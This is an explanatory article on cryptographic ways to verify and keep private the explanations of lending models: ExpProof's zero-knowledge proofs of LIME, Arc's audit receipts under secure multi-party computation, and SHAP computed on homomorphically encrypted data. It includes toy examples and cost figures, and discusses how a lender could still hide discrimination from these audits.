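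The lender and the customer supply the randomness together so that the lender can't choose convenient random copies. The lender commits in advance to a secret number, and the customer sends another number with her form. Their sum is the key to a hash function, which scrambles its input into random-looking numbers that determine the noise in LIME's copies. In a toy version modulo 997, the lender has committed to 400 and the customer sends 700, so the key is 103. To get key 50 instead, the lender would have had to commit to 347 before seeing the customer's number. The customer can't choose the copies either, because she doesn't know the 400. A lender that dislikes the result could still claim a technical fault and ask for a new number, but the customer would notice the request.

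### Checking LIME's answer without solving for it

The lender has to prove the model's prediction for every copy, and then that LIME's linear model is the best fit to those predictions. The best fit minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights that keeps the explanation short. ExpProof checks the finished answer, because finding the minimum takes many steps and proving each of them would be slow.

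Take one feature with a value of 1 and a model output of 3. If the penalty is simply the size of the weight w, LIME minimises

½(w − 3)² + |w|.

For any v between −1 and 1, this cost is at least 3v − ½v² whatever w is, because (3 − w − v)² is never negative and |w| is never less than vw. With v = 1, the bound is 2.5. If the lender reports w = 2, the cost is ½ + 2 = 2.5, so 2 must be the best weight. The proof needs only w = 2 and v = 1, however the lender found them. If the lender tries to hide the feature by reporting w = 0, the cost is 4.5, but the bound never exceeds 2.5 for any permitted v.

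The difference between the cost and the bound is called the duality gap. In practice it is rarely exactly zero, because the proof software rounds the weights, so the check accepts any gap up to a public limit.

The lender can report an inaccurate weight and still meet that limit. In the example, a limit of 0.005 accepts every weight from 1.9 to 2.1. If the feature varied only a fifth as much, the same limit would allow an error five times as large, because a wrong weight would change the predictions less. ExpProof's copies stay close to the original form, so their features vary little, and a loose limit could let a lender understate an embarrassing weight.

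### Explanation quality and cost

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the Adult census data and on data about credit card customers and German loan applicants. The datasets had 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimals lowered accuracy by about 1%. LIME used 300 copies per explanation and reported the five most important features.

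They compared four variants of LIME, using Gaussian or uniform noise, with or without extra weight for the closest copies. To measure quality, they took 1,000 points near the applicant and counted how often the explanation and the model predicted the same class. The differences were mostly within the margin of error, although Gaussian noise did slightly better on the credit card data, which had the most features. They therefore recommend Gaussian noise without the extra weighting, which avoids one step of the proof.

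An explanation can score well on this measure while explaining nothing. If the model refuses everyone near the applicant, a linear model that always answers "refused" agrees with it perfectly. BorderLIME, another variant tested in the paper, addresses this by moving away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then explaining the model at the nearest such point. Its explanations matched the model at least as well as standard LIME's, but the proof must also cover the search. The computational requirements below are for the recommended kind of noise.

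| Model | Method | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

For every variant of standard LIME on neural networks, the proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was no larger than about 13 KB. The applicant's phone could easily check such a proof. At 1.17 minutes per proof, a lender with one such server could prove about 1,200 explanations a day. But the networks are tiny, and the proof for a larger one would have to include each of its calculations about 300 times, once for each copy of the network.

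### A valid proof of a misleading explanation

ExpProof does not stop the deception that Slack and colleagues demonstrated. The lender can train one network that contains the discriminatory rule, the harmless rule and the detector, and commit to that network. LIME then runs as agreed and returns the harmless rule, and the proof is valid. An applicant might trust this explanation more than one without a proof. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot catch a model trained to produce innocent explanations.

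The copies might be harder for the detector to identify than before. ExpProof's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 1 in the original attack on LIME, so the copies look more like real forms. But even a little noise on a yes-or-no entry produces a value that no applicant would enter. Yadav and colleagues did not test the attack against their variants.

They suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the committed weights came from a stated training procedure. This would help only if someone also checked the training data, because a lender could mix artificial forms with harmless answers into the real records, and the stated procedure would still produce a deceptive model.

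The commitment still makes other audits more useful. If a regulator tests the committed model with pairs of realistic forms, the lender cannot later switch to a different model for its customers, as long as it must prove that each decision came from the committed model. Without a commitment, the regulator's findings apply only to the model it tested.

ExpProof protects the lender's secrets but not the applicant's. Her form is a public input to the proof, so the lender reads it as usual. The guarantee for the weights covers only what the proof itself could reveal, so it does not prevent her from using the explanations to copy the model.

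### Receipts for later audits

The applicant may want an explanation only months later, when she suspects that something went wrong. This is difficult to provide if the model, the training data and her form were all secret. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, which uses secure multi-party computation for training, prediction and auditing. Several banks could use it to train a joint credit model without showing each other their borrowers' records. Each bank would split its records into secret shares and distribute them among a few computers, which carry out all three steps together.

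The computers don't have to keep the secret data between these stages, so the banks must enter their records again for an audit. A bank could then substitute more flattering records. Arc prevents this with a receipt that the applicant gets with her prediction. The receipt contains the parties' signatures and commitments to the training data, the randomness used in training, the model, her form and the result. If a bank's data no longer match its commitment, the audit stops and identifies the bank. Arc also rejects audit requests for predictions that the system never made.

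Checking the data against a commitment is the difficult part, because recomputing an ordinary commitment inside the joint computation is slow. Arc instead treats a bank's figures as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the figures 3 and 4, the polynomial is 3B + 4B². After the bank enters its data, the computers draw a random value for B, such as 10, and evaluate the polynomial on the secret shares, which gives 430. The bank must then prove that the polynomial in its earlier commitment has the same value at 10. If the bank had entered 5 instead of 3, the computers would have got 450 and the proof would have failed.

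Two different lists of d numbers give the same result for at most d values of B. With two figures and arithmetic modulo 997, a cheat would have at most a 2 in 997 chance of escaping detection, and the real modulus is much larger. The bank also adds a committed random number to its polynomial so that the 430 reveals nothing about its data. Each computer can evaluate the polynomial on its own shares without exchanging messages, so the check adds little overhead.

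Lycklama and colleagues measured running times with three computers on a local network and extrapolated the longer times below from shorter runs. The times apply when every party follows the protocol. The last column is for commitments made with an ordinary hash function.

| Model | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 2 minutes | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
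| Small image network, MNIST | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Larger image network, CIFAR-10 | 15.2 hours | 4.2 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT, a language model | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

Protection against malicious parties raised the CIFAR-10 training time to 5.3 days and Arc's share to 13 minutes. Over a slower, long-distance network, this training would take an estimated 49 weeks, including 1.6 hours for Arc. The receipts therefore add little to the time secure training takes. Producing a receipt for a single prediction takes at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but this is only a few seconds for small models and a few minutes for BERT. A receipt takes up 720 bytes, whatever the size of the model or the training data.

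### A SHAP audit on secret data

One of Arc's audits explains a past prediction with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets. For each subset, the computers keep the applicant's values for the features in the subset and take the rest from a training record. They predict the result, repeat this for every training record and average the predictions. Each combination of subset and training record requires one secure prediction, so 100 subsets require 5,000 predictions with 50 records and three million with 30,000.

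The rest of the calculation is simple. If ŷ is the list of average predictions, the Shapley values are

φ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW ŷ.

The matrix Z records which features each subset contains, and W contains the subsets' weights. Neither depends on the applicant's form, so the computers can openly calculate everything that multiplies ŷ. Each Shapley value is then a sum of the secret predictions, each multiplied by a known number.

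Arc makes discrimination harder to hide than ExpProof does, because the joint computation trains the model by a fixed procedure and a model owner cannot add a detector later. If an owner trains a model on unencrypted data instead, Arc requires a proof of training. But the banks still choose their own records, and artificial forms in those records could train the model to behave harmlessly on SHAP's copies. The receipt would still be accurate, since it would record that the model was trained on those forms.

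Another audit scores how much each training record contributed to a prediction. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves such scores, computed as Shapley values, in zero knowledge. It keeps the proof smaller by sorting records into buckets and committing to the counts in each bucket instead of to every pair of training and test records. Because the scores are for training records, they would not show the applicant whether her debt or her income counted against her.

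A decision tree needs much less computation than Kernel SHAP. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a protocol that trains a tree under secure multi-party computation and compares the leaf a person reached with one that gives a different answer. In the earlier loan tree, a refused applicant has a debt above 14 and an income below 60. The protocol could contrast her with people whose debt is at most 14. It also shows her an artificial example from the other leaf, so she doesn't have to see a real borrower's record.

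### Computing the explanation on ciphertexts

Arc relies on several computers that do not all collude, while homomorphic encryption lets one server do the whole calculation. Computing a Shapley value this way is easy for a linear model. For example, the toy cipher can encrypt the applicant's 2 years in the job as (30, 231), with s = 7 and an error of 1. The Shapley value is the weight times the difference between her years and the average, or 2 × (2 − 5) = −6.

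The server doubles the ciphertext to get (60, 462), then subtracts the weighted average, 10, by taking 100 from the second part, which gives (60, 362). Her phone computes 362 − 60·7 = −58, divides by ten and rounds to −6. This is the value in her original SHAP report, and the server computed its encrypted form without access to the unencrypted 2 or −6.

A neural network takes more work, but the same formula for φ applies. The server can combine the encrypted form with its own background records by multiplying her figures by 1 or 0 and adding the replacements. It can then combine the encrypted predictions using known numbers. The explanation is slow because it requires many predictions. In *Navigating the Trade-Off Between Explainability and Privacy*, Schmidt, Pietsch and colleagues (2024) name this overhead and the difficulty of non-linear functions as the main obstacles to explaining models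 on encrypted data.

*Explainable AI with Homomorphic Encryption for Secure Cloud-Based ECG Analysis* (2025) combines explanations with encrypted prediction for heart recordings. A neural network classified recordings from the MIT-BIH database with 94.2% accuracy. An encrypted prediction took 420 milliseconds on average, so 5,000 in a row would take 35 minutes. The system explains its results with SHAP, and the paper reports 91% agreement with cardiologists. The abstract describes encrypted prediction but does not claim that SHAP itself ran on ciphertexts, so the result supports encrypted diagnosis accompanied by an explanation, but not computing the explanation under encryption.

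Schmidt and colleagues avoided this computation in a service that predicts when a machine tool will wear out. The customer sends encrypted measurements, and the model's owner computes the prediction without reading them. The customer gets a chart instead of attributions. The chart compares the measurements with the training data to show whether the model has learned from similar cases, but it doesn't show why the model made its prediction.

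The chart has three versions. The simplest shows only the range of each feature in the training data. The second uses three colours to show how similar the customer's values are to the training data, and a customer who tries enough different values can work out how the data are distributed. The most detailed plots all the training points. Even the simplest version could reveal a borrower's actual income if a lender used it, because the top of the income range is the highest income in the training data unless the lender rounds it.

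### What the recipient can still infer

| Approach | Who can read the form | Who can read the explanation | Why the customer can believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | customer and owner | customer and owner | zero-knowledge proof |
| Arc with secure prediction | customer | customer | joint computation and receipts |
| Explanation under homomorphic encryption | customer | customer | trust in the server |

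The table's entry for Arc assumes that not too many of the computers collude. With homomorphic encryption, the applicant would also need a proof that the server had computed the explanation at all.

Encryption stops the server from reading the form or the explanation, but anyone who receives the decrypted explanation can still use it to copy the model, work out the applicant's figures or find out who was in the training data. Lycklama and colleagues therefore exclude the audit's result from their secrecy guarantee and advise choosing carefully which audits to allow.
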